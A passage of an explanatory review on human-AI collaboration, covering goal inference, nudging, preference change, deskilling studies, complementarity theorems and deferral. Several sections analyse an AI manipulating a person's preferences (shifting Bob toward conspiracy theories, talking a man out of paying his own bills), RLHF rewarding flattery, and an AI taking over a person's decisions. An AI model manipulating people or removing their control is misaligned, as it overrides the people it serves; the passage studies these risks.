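In 2022 they expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct goals, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they found that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred goal. In a long synthesis of this work, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they add that nobody will realistically remove all such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Their results probably differ from those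 of Hong and colleagues largely because of how much the AI has to infer. An AI that only needs to infer the position of a landing pad has less room for error than one that could attribute any goal to the person.

### A model that predicts people well

If simple models of people are the problem, a much better model might help. In 2025, Binz and colleagues published one in *Nature* called Centaur, a language model they trained further on records of psychology experiments. The name does not refer to pairs of people and AI systems. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment on Centaur, reports that the records covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and that Centaur predicted people's choices better than every specialised model built for a single task.

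*Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, so its success at prediction does not explain how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a related criticism, focusing on the two-step task. People in this task can plan ahead, which is the better strategy, or repeat choices that were rewarded before. Centaur's average error score for predicting their choices was 0.51, where 0 is perfect and guessing between two options scores 0.69. That corresponds to assigning a probability of about 60% to the choice the person made. When Centaur did the task itself, it reproduced the human mixture of planners and repeaters.

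To help those people, an AI would need to know which of them were making a mistake. The experimenters can tell because they set the task and know what counts as doing well. But the choices alone don't show that repeating is a weakness, since someone might repeat a choice because planning is tiring and the prize is small. A perfect version of Centaur would give an AI a complete description of what people do, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already has, but all the accounts in the table would still fit that description.

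One version of Shah and colleagues' network learned goals and planning together, without starting from a rational planner. It predicted what a rational simulated person would do on new grids with 72.4% accuracy, while no other version exceeded 63.6%. But acting on the goals it inferred earned only 2.6% of the possible reward.

Data like Centaur's could still help. In many experiments the researchers know what participants are trying to achieve, so the data can show how people fall short. An AI could then look for the same weaknesses elsewhere, much as Shah and colleagues' network did after its 7,000 tasks with known goals. This works only if people plan the same way outside the laboratory as in it, but Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

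The same caution applies to AI systems that learn from people's ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such training can produce useful behaviour without showing what is good for the raters.

### Which limits should an AI work around?

Even an AI with a complete account of someone's biases would have to decide which to correct. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended steering people towards better choices without forbidding any option, for example by putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. They argued that a cafeteria has to arrange its food somehow, so it may as well do so in a way that leaves people better off by their own standards. An AI driver also has to propose some road. The person is free to refuse the detour, and it takes them to the restaurant they asked for.

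The charge of paternalism is that somebody else has decided what the driver really wants. The theorem strengthens this charge. If behaviour cannot show that the doughnut was a mistake, then calling it one is the designer's judgement. The economist Robert Sugden has objected to nudging on similar grounds. He argues that nudging assumes a perfectly rational person trapped inside the real one, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such a person.

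The way the detour works is also questionable. The driver in the simulation went along with it only because objecting was too much trouble, and never agreed that avoiding the shop was a good idea.

Defenders can reply that the driver asked for the vegan restaurant and regrets the doughnut afterwards, so the standard is the driver's own. This reply is strong when the person regrets departing from their request, but weaker when they don't. Someone may ask for a strict diet out of guilt, enjoy breaking it and feel no regret. Holding them to the request puts their earlier plan ahead of what they want when they eat.

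Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, without some further limit, an AI serving the goals of a less than fully rational person can nearly always do better by making the decisions itself. They find this conclusion dark, and say that their mathematics does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination. The centaur model's rule against removing options would prevent such a takeover, even if the AI had misjudged how much the person values deciding for themselves.

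Some limitations are easier than others to tell apart from goals. If a driver thinks an open road is closed, the AI can check the road and see that the belief is false while knowing very little about the driver's goals. A man who forgets he has paid a bill and pays it again will almost certainly agree that he made a mistake. In these cases, an AI can correct the error, or just mention it, with little risk of imposing someone else's values.

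An AI can check whether impatience or caution is a goal or a limitation only against the person's own view, and even that view can be unsettled. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of a famous puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The AI therefore has good reason to ask before it works around a person's impatience or caution.

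The AI could, for instance, propose the detour well before the shop and give the reason. A driver who wants a doughnut would refuse, and one who thinks the road is closed would probably say so. Their answers would also help the AI tell the explanations apart. A driver who is sure they can resist may also refuse, and then stop at the shop as before. The AI can let them, and ask afterwards whether they would like the detour next time.

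## What if the help changes the person?

A human-relative objective depends on both what a person wants and what they do. In the centaur model, the AI's help leaves both unchanged. But someone who uses an AI every day for a year may come to want different things and become better or worse at doing things without it.

An AI that foresees a loss of skill can weigh it against the benefits of helping, using the person's goals as the measure. A change in what the person wants is harder to deal with because it alters the measure. Suppose the retired man minds having a bill handled for him a tenth as much as he minds a mishandled bill, so $w = 0.1$. An AI that ran the account alone would then score $1 + 100 \times 0.1 = 11$, where lower is better, and the man and the AI together would still score 4. The AI should therefore leave him in charge. But if it could persuade him that paying bills is a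 chore, $w$ would fall to 0 and running the account alone would score 1. An AI that goes by his wishes at the end of the year therefore has a reason to talk him out of wanting to pay his own bills. The rule against removing options would not prevent this, because he could still pay any bill he liked.

### When an AI can change what someone wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP to describe such situations. In their model the person has a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers everything that affects how they judge the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. In the basic assistance game $\theta$ stays fixed, but here an action by the AI can change both the situation and the person, with probabilities

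$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

If the help changes a person, they may value the same step differently next month than they do today. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it doesn't, he has his original views. Bob's payoffs depend on which of the two he is:

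| | AI shows nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his original views and the AI plans for five steps. Its best policy depends on whose judgement it uses:

| Whose judgement counts | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 50 | −500 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 50 | 300 |
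| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 |

The 300 comes from one step at −100, before Bob has changed his mind, and four at 100. An AI that follows his current or final preferences will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he will approve of the change by the end.

Carroll and colleagues think some existing systems have objectives like these. A recommender system that learns from clicks roughly optimizes for what users like at each moment. RLHF is closer to optimizing for final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when the answer may already have flattered or misled them.

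Following Bob's initial preferences protects him in this example only because he started out with views that most people would want the AI to respect. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy material and try to restore his old views if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*.

An AI that acts on a person's initial preferences may even have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Left alone, he would never pursue it. The AI encourages him, he becomes a poet, and he finds that he hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him because it still goes by the ambition he started with.

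Carroll and colleagues then use Bob's payoffs in a different story. Diana is lying on the couch, tired, and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise (−100). Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges (100) and wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. But the two problems are mathematically identical, so no objective that uses only these numbers can produce both results.

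One could object that Diana chose to have a personal trainer, whereas Bob never asked anyone to change his views. The model can't explicitly represent people's wishes about how their own wishes should change, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. Adding such wishes would help, but they can change too. In another of their examples, Alice tells her AI to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, so the AI still has to decide which instruction to follow.

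### Objectives that try to avoid influence

Carroll and colleagues also compare five objectives that limit the AI's influence or try to pick the right preferences in advance:

| What the AI goes by | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The preferences the person would have had at each step without the AI | It still pushes the reluctant poet into poetry, and gives up on helping people develop better preferences than they would have had anyway |
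| Current preferences, as long as the AI does not alter how they develop | Doing nothing is often the only policy left |
| Current preferences, looking only one step ahead | The AI ignores later harm and cannot carry out long plans |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences the person could come to have, all of which must favour the AI's policy over doing nothing | A single objection is enough to block the AI |

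The requirement in the last row, which Carroll and colleagues call *unambiguous desirability*, is that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta \,\Big|\, \pi_{\text{AI}}\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta \,\Big|\, \text{AI does nothing}\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

This guarantees that the AI leaves the person no worse off by any preferences they might have. It protects Bob, since by his original preferences the conspiracy theories score −500 against 50. But it also stops the AI from ever nudging Diana, because the tired Diana objects. The same problem could affect tutors and therapy chatbots, whose purpose is to change people.

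Looking only one step ahead protects Bob as well. If the AI goes by his current preferences and plans for $H$ steps, it gains from changing his views only when

$$-100 + 100(H-1) > 10H$$

which requires at least three steps. With clickbait, however, a short horizon makes things worse. A sensational headline gets a click now and costs the user's trust later, and an AI that looks one step ahead takes no account of the later cost. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

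They also prove a general result for cases where a person can switch from one set of preferences to another but never back. An AI that goes by the person's current preferences and plans far enough ahead will cause the switch if it could satisfy the changed person better on average than it could ever satisfy the original one.

Carroll and colleagues invented the payoffs in these examples, so the examples show that each objective can fail but not how often. They also assume that the AI knows every set of preferences a person could have and how each action would change them. Since the objectives can fail even with that knowledge, better methods for learning what people want would not remove the difficulty.

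Some apparent changes in preference are easier to deal with because only the person's beliefs have changed, as when an AI tells a driver that a road is open and the driver takes it. Carroll and colleagues agree that such cases should not generally count as changes in the reward function, but point out that current reward-learning methods rarely make this distinction. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually help each other acceptably without a theory of which changes are legitimate.

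### Do people lose skills when an AI helps them?

Some of the best evidence on skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without the AI and 25.3% in those they did with it. Someone looking only at the later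 period would therefore have concluded that the AI raised detection by about three percentage points.

The six-point fall has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who rely on the AI become less focused without it. But the centres also became busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as it would if their earlier rates had been high by chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*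 (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had an AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The doctors did 5,013 examinations in all. The researchers measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

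| | Before | With the AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among the less experienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. The 36.3% is weak evidence of lasting improvement, because the three doctors with the lowest rates did few examinations in the last phase. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in that phase were about the same as at the start.

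Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and suggest that the loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to depend on the AI, since it did not help them find more polyps. The trial is too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, whereas the Polish estimate was 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma.

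*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) is a three-year study of 4,712 colonoscopies at a single hospital after it had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those with low rates stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that doctors do worse without AI only while they also use it elsewhere, because these doctors seem to have worked in both kinds of room. However, the doctors who improved might have done so over three years anyway. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI.

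These results make a large and lasting loss of skill unlikely for colonoscopy, but a smaller or temporary one is still possible. They also concern a skill the doctors already had and kept practising.

### Doing a task without learning it

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether AI helps people gain a skill they lack. They ran a randomised trial with 573 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had no coding experience. One group received ChatGPT (using GPT-4) and a 20-minute training session. The control group received training in public resources, including Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each consultant then had 90 minutes for each of two data science tasks, designed so that ChatGPT could not solve them alone.

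Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Those who already had some coding skills did as well on coding and statistics as BCG's data scientists, who worked without AI. When all the consultants later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it did no better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes a person stronger only while they wear it.

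This is augmentation without any sign of extra learning, though a few hours is a short time to learn data science. The control group had also been practising, so equal scores do not show that nobody learned anything. The sample is somewhat unclear, because the paper mentions 986 participants and 487 who submitted work as well as the 573 consultants. Many may have dropped out.

How people use an AI may affect what they learn from it. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (2026), Candelon, Kellogg, Lifshitz and Randazzo describe an experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to solve a business problem. From nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI, they identified three styles:

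| Style | Share of consultants | How they worked | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | went back and forth with the AI throughout | how to work with AI |
| Centaur | 14% | kept control and used the AI for particular parts | more about the business problem |
| Self-automator | 27% | handed over the work and changed little | neither |

"Centaur" here refers to a consultant's style of work, not to the AI's goal. The centaurs gave the right answer most often, but the consultants chose their own styles, and the more capable ones may have been more inclined to keep control. Randomly assigning the styles would show whether working like a centaur makes people more accurate or helps them learn more.

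MIT Sloan reports some ideas for preserving learning, such as showing people how uncertain the AI's answer is, or having them answer a few questions before they consult it. These make the AI slower to use, and people in a hurry may not want them.

### Does it matter if the tool is always there?

The BCG Henderson Institute, which helped run the trial with Wiles, argues that businesses should judge the worker and the AI as a unit. On this view, a worker's skill without the AI matters little if the AI is always available, much as few people worry that calculators have made them worse at long division.

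This argument works well for a tool that is almost always right. It is weaker when the person needs the skill to notice the tool's mistakes. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share $e$ of cases and the person catches a share $c$ of its errors without spoiling any correct answers. Together they are wrong in a share

$$e\,(1 - c)$$

of cases. If the AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and the person catches 60% of its errors, 4 errors remain. If their skill fades until they catch only 20%, 8 remain, even though the AI is available every time. With a tool that is wrong once in 10,000 cases, the same loss of skill adds only 4 errors per 100,000.

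The BCG Henderson Institute warns that employees may not know enough to tell when the AI has made a mistake. The trial supports this concern, since consultants who had used ChatGPT were worse than the control group at guessing which problems it could solve, and they overestimated it. Asking the AI to check its own work doesn't reliably solve this. Some of Candelon and colleagues' cyborgs did so and were persuaded by its confident arguments for a wrong answer.

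A person can sometimes check a result without being able to produce it. For example, a consultant who cannot write a program can still test it on a small table whose right answer they know. Rousse and Scapini argue in the *Journal of Expertise* that people who supervise work they could not do themselves develop a new kind of expertise in working with AI. This expertise may compensate for some lost skills, but it also takes practice, and the self-automators got very little.

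The comparison with calculators has another limit in colonoscopy. The AI can mark only what the camera shows, so it cannot make up for a doctor who no longer looks carefully behind the folds of the bowel. In Poland, even the doctors using the AI found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced. The difference could be due to chance, but if the doctors did lose some skill, there is no sign that the AI fully made up for it.

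Some people also want to keep a skill for its own sake. If the retired man wants to stay able to run his accounts, his AI could let him look through each batch of bills first, then point out any duplicate he missed. This is slower than flagging duplicates at once, and he might miss more of them if he stops reading the prompts. An AI that aimed only to minimize this month's errors would flag everything immediately.

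After a few years of that, he might no longer be able to manage without the AI, and might stop wanting to. He would then sincerely say that he was happy to hand over the account. An AI that goes by his final preferences would count this as a success, while one that goes by his initial preferences would have tried to prevent it.

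## When can a person and an AI together decide better than either alone?

If the retired man hands over his account, the AI makes every decision by itself. This reduces accuracy only if he and the AI could make fewer mistakes together than the AI makes alone.

### How well a pair could do

Suppose a doctor judges 100 scans and gets 20 wrong. One AI gets only 10 wrong, but the doctor gets those same 10 wrong too. Choosing between their answers can give at most 90 correct judgments, which is no better than the AI alone. A less accurate AI gets 20 wrong, but the doctor gets all of those right. At least one of the two is now right on every scan, so the pair could get all 100 right if it always chose the right answer.

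A pair that always adopts one partner's answer can be right in at most a share

$$1 - P(\text{both wrong})$$

of cases. Going beyond this takes a discussion that produces an answer neither partner started with.

Hemmer and colleagues tested in two experiments whether differences in information and in ability raise this limit. In the first, people valued houses with the help of an AI. Both had a table of facts about each house, but only the people could see a photograph. In the second, people classified images with AIs whose abilities differed from theirs to varying degrees. Both kinds of difference raised the score a pair could reach by choosing well between the person's answer and the AI's, and pairs used enough of that potential to do better than either partner alone.

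However, this potential improves decisions only if the pair can settle their disagreements better than chance. The doctor and the less accurate AI disagree on 40 scans. If they settle each disagreement by tossing a coin, they will be right on about 20 of those and on the 60 where they agree, for a total of about 80, the same as each scores alone.

### Settling disagreements

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give an exact condition for when a person and an AI together answer yes-or-no questions better than either alone. The person answers first, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final decision. The condition assumes that the person keeps any answer the AI agrees with. The pair then does better than either alone exactly when the final decision is right more often than wrong both when the person keeps their answer despite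 the AI's disagreement and when they switch to the AI's answer.

The proof is a matter of counting. The pair's decisions differ from the AI's only where the pair sided with the person. Each of those that the pair gets right is one the AI got wrong, and the reverse. If $p$ counts the cases where the pair sided with the person against the AI, and $a$ those where it sided with the AI against the person, then

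$$\text{right}_{\text{pair}} - \text{right}_{\text{AI}} = p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{right}_{\text{pair}} - \text{right}_{\text{person}} = a_{\text{right}} - a_{\text{wrong}}$$

When the AI is better than the person, only the difference on the left needs checking, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

Campagner and colleagues counted these cases in seven studies of clinicians. In five of them, researchers simulated the AI.

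| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Sided with person: right / wrong | Sided with AI: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Bleeding in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Inflamed small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
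| Colorectal growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |

In the knee study, the radiologists kept their own answer 440 times when the AI disagreed, and they were wrong in 238 of them. Those decisions alone gave the pair 36 fewer correct answers than the AI. In the spinal X-ray study, the doctors were right in 45 of the 54 cases where they kept their own answer over the AI's, and the pair did much better than either the doctors or the AI alone.

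The X-ray study does not fit the simple condition, though, because in 26 cases the doctors ended up rejecting an answer that they and the AI had both given. They were right to do so 10 times and wrong 16 times. Campagner and colleagues therefore prove a more general theorem. Let $d$ be the number of shared right answers that the pair spoiled minus the number of shared wrong answers that it repaired. The pair beats both partners exactly when

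$$p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{wrong}} > d \quad\text{and}\quad a_{\text{right}} - a_{\text{wrong}} > d$$

For the X-rays, $d$ is 6 and the two differences are 36 and 33. The knee study also had 12 such cases, and 11 of them were mistakes, which widened the pair's deficit from 36 to 46.

A doctor who rejects an answer shared with the AI has presumably noticed something on a second look at the image, so part of the gain in studies like these may come from that second look rather than the AI. The sizes of the X-ray and knee studies are also unclear. In the X-ray study, seven doctors judging 12 images would make 84 decisions, but the counts add up to 288. In the knee study, 12 radiologists judging 120 images would make 1,440, but the counts add up to 1,548.

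The AI was better than the person in all four studies where the pair fell short, and the person was better in the three where the pair succeeded. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their own counts suggest that the pairs fell short because clinicians seldom let the AI correct them. In those four studies, clinicians who had the right answer when the AI was wrong kept it about 85% of the time or more, while those who had the wrong answer when the AI was right switched only 16% to 41% of the time.

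Researchers often recommend *appropriate reliance*, which means usually following the AI when it is right and usually rejecting it when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance isn't enough to beat the AI. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 cases, and the AI is right in 90 of them and the person in the other 10. The person accepts the AI's answer in 60 of the 90 and rejects it in 9 of the 10. This meets the definition, but the person gets only 69 of the cases right, while the AI alone would have got 90. Appropriate reliance isn't necessary either. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right switched to its answer only a third of the time, and the clinicians and the AI still did better together than either did alone.

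The conditions can explain a result only after someone knows the right answers. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI about a knee scan doesn't know the right answer yet and needs some sign of which of them to believe.

### Following the more confident partner

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that there is no safe rule for combining a person's and an AI's judgments based on their confidence, whether they average their probabilities or go with whoever is more certain. This is true even if both are *calibrated*, meaning that of all the patients to whom a doctor gives an 80% chance of being ill, for example, 80% are ill.

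Their theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the partners' probabilities into a yes or a no. A rule that never does worse than the less accurate partner must always follow the same partner, except when the other is completely certain. Any rule that really combines the two partners' probabilities will therefore sometimes do worse than both partners.

Their proof contains a recipe for building such a case. Suppose a doctor and an AI judge 17 patients as follows:

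| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | ill | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | ill | 100% | 40% | 70% |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Of the 15 patients to whom the doctor gives an 80% chance of illness, 12 are ill, and of the five to whom the AI gives 40%, two are ill. The doctor alone diagnoses 14 of the 17 patients correctly, and the AI alone diagnoses 15. Averaging their probabilities gives the wrong answer for the three healthy patients, so it gets 14 right. If 17 more patients are added with the roles exchanged, the doctor and the AI each diagnose 29 of the 34 correctly, while averaging gets 28 right, as does following the more confident partner.

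The doctor's 80% is accurate on average, but not for patients to whom the AI gives 40%, all of whom are healthy. A hospital that had recorded both partners' judgements and the outcomes would have noticed this and could have got all 34 right. Calibration measures how often each partner is right overall, not how often they are right when the other disagrees.

Certainty is an exception because the other partner's beliefs can't change it. Peng and colleagues suggest having one partner make the decisions and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes. The theorem guarantees that this works only if the partner who steps in is never wrong when certain. Being 95% confident isn't enough, because that partner may still be wrong every time the two disagree.

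This result describes the worst case, so it does not show that averaging usually fails. It also covers only yes-or-no decisions scored as right or wrong. If the score is the squared error of the probability, averaging never does worse than the less accurate partner. Combining opinions also works well when people err independently, as in a large jury whose members are each more likely right than wrong. No one can guarantee that a doctor and an AI looking at the same scan will err independently, so learning from records is the more promising way to combine their judgments.

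### Knowing where each partner is weak

Records can show which kinds of case each partner handles badly. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, model this by sorting cases into types and assuming that, within each type, the pair's average loss lies between the person's and the AI's. Under that assumption, the pair cannot beat both partners if one partner is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the pair gives the person's view the same weight on every type.

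In their main example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease and is off by 0.75 grades on average, while an AI is off by 0.50. There are two equally common types of patient. The pair gives the doctor's view a weight of 0.25 for type 1 and 0.75 for type 2. Whether this is good enough depends on how the errors fall:

| | Doctor | AI | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moderate contrast:* type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
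| type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| *Strong contrast:* type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor's average, the AI's average and the weights are the same in both halves of the table, but the pair beats the AI only when the contrast is strong.

Donahue and colleagues also give the general condition. Let $h$ and $a$ be the person's and the AI's losses on a type, $H$ and $A$ their averages over all types, and $w$ the weight on the person. If the AI is better on average, the pair beats both partners exactly when

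$$(H - A)\,\mathbb{E}[w] \;<\; \mathrm{Cov}(w,\; a - h)$$

The left side is what the pair loses by giving weight to the weaker partner. The covariance on the right measures how much that weight tends to rise in cases where the person is the better judge. In the example, the left side is $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. The right side is 0.100 with the moderate contrast. With the strong contrast it is 0.175, which exceeds the left side by 0.05, and this equals the pair's advantage over the AI.

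A person and an AI can gain from working together even when both find the same things difficult, such as blurry images, as long as one of them copes much better with the difficulty than the other.

Some patients can be worse off with the pair even when it does better overall. With the strong contrast, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the pair. Donahue and colleagues prove that whenever a pair beats both partners, it does no better than the unaided person on at least one type of case. Their proof assumes that a pair never does better on a type than its better partner does. Under that assumption, a pair could beat the person on every type only if the AI did too, and then the pair could not beat the AI. The result might not hold for a pair that solves new cases through discussion. It matters most when the types correspond to groups such as men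 and women, or rich and poor, although in this example the gap between the two types of patient also shrinks, from 0.80 with the doctor alone to 0.02 with the pair.

### Training an AI for the pair's result

Developers usually train an AI to be as accurate as possible alone, but this may not make it the best partner. Suppose a pathologist correctly judges 49 of 50 clear slides and 30 of 50 faint ones. A small AI trained for its own accuracy gets 45 clear and 30 faint slides right, 75 in all. With different training, the same AI gets 25 clear and 45 faint slides right, 70 in all. If each kind of slide goes to whoever judges it better, the pair gets 79 right with the more accurate AI, the same as the pathologist alone, and 94 with the less accurate one.

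Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, turned this idea into a training method. Their AI decides for each case whether to ask a person, which costs $c$. During training, a number $q$ between 0 and 1 expresses how strongly the AI leans towards asking. If $m$ is the AI's own prediction, $h$ the person's recorded answer and $y$ the right answer, training minimises

$$\ell\big(y,\; q\,h + (1-q)\,m\big) + c\,q$$

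where $\ell$ measures the error. When $q$ is close to 1, the AI's own prediction hardly affects the result, so training improves its predictions on the cases it will keep.

In one test, the task was to find cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using slides from women with a history of breast cancer. About 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group that made up only 10% of the slides. An AI trained for its own accuracy got 29% of that group wrong. An AI trained for the combined result of pathologist and AI got none of them wrong, but made more errors on slides where the pathologists were almost perfect. The total loss fell by only 2%. The test was also small, with 127 slides in all and about 13 in that group.

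A larger test, in which volunteers classified galaxies, provides stronger evidence. Training for the pair reduced the loss by 39% on average for the simplest AI and by about 9% for larger ones. Wilder and colleagues explain that a small AI has to make some errors, so it matters a great deal where it makes them. An AI with enough capacity and data to do everything well faces fewer of these tradeoffs.

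In these tests the AI chose when to involve a person. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied the opposite arrangement, where the person either accepts the AI's recommendation or works out the answer without it. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and solving a case oneself costs $\lambda$ in effort. If the person is right with probability $a$ when working alone, they should accept the recommendation when the AI's confidence is at least

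$$a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

For a person who is always right, with $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the threshold is 75%. The person ignores any recommendation below it, so it doesn't matter whether those recommendations are right. An AI can give up accuracy below the threshold if that makes its answers above it more reliable.

Training the AI to raise the pair's payoff worked on artificial data that Bansal and colleagues made to illustrate the idea. The AI's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, but the pair's average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On all four real data sets, which concerned credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the pair's payoff fell. This is probably because training maximised an expected payoff, which depends on how much probability the AI gives to the right answer, rather than the payoff itself. An AI can raise the expected payoff by becoming more confident in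 answers it already gets right, which doesn't help a person who already accepts them.

On one of the credit data sets, the AI learned never to be confident, so the person made every decision and the pair scored 0.500, when it would have scored 0.575 with the ordinary AI. The argument for training an AI as a partner is sound, but this experiment shows that a slightly wrong training target can do more harm than the approach does good. The experiment also used simulated people who always followed the acceptance rule.

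### Learning when to hand over a case

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a method for deferral. The AI should hand over a case $x$ when the person is at least as likely to be right about it as the AI's own best answer:

$$\max_y P(y \mid x) \;\le\; P(\text{person right} \mid x)$$

One method teaches an AI when to hand a case to a person by treating handing over as one more answer the AI can give. An AI that sorts images into ten categories then has eleven outputs. For each training image, the method rewards the AI for naming the right category and, if the person got that image right, also for handing it over. The AI thus learns from the person's answers as well as the correct ones, which gives it information about the person that calibrated confidence leaves out.

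A simpler method trains one model to do the task and another to predict when the person will be right, then compares their confidence. It needs more data than the combined method. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half the categories and guessed at the rest, it got 62% right and the combined method got 70%. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag used real people's labels to simulate an average person, who was right 95.2% of the time. The combined method raised this to 96.3%, with the AI deciding about half the images itself, while the simpler method scored 95.1%.

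Deferral can also make a system less fair than either the AI or the person alone. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the AI alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.45 when the simpler method divided the tweets between them.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends deferral to several experts with a limited budget, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends it to experts who vary. A single expert's accuracy can also change. If a doctor's skills fade because the AI takes most of the cases, last year's records will overstate how often the doctor is right, and the AI will hand over cases it should now keep.

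Deferral also breaks the centaur model's rule against removing options, because the person has no say in the cases the AI keeps.

### An adviser needs trust

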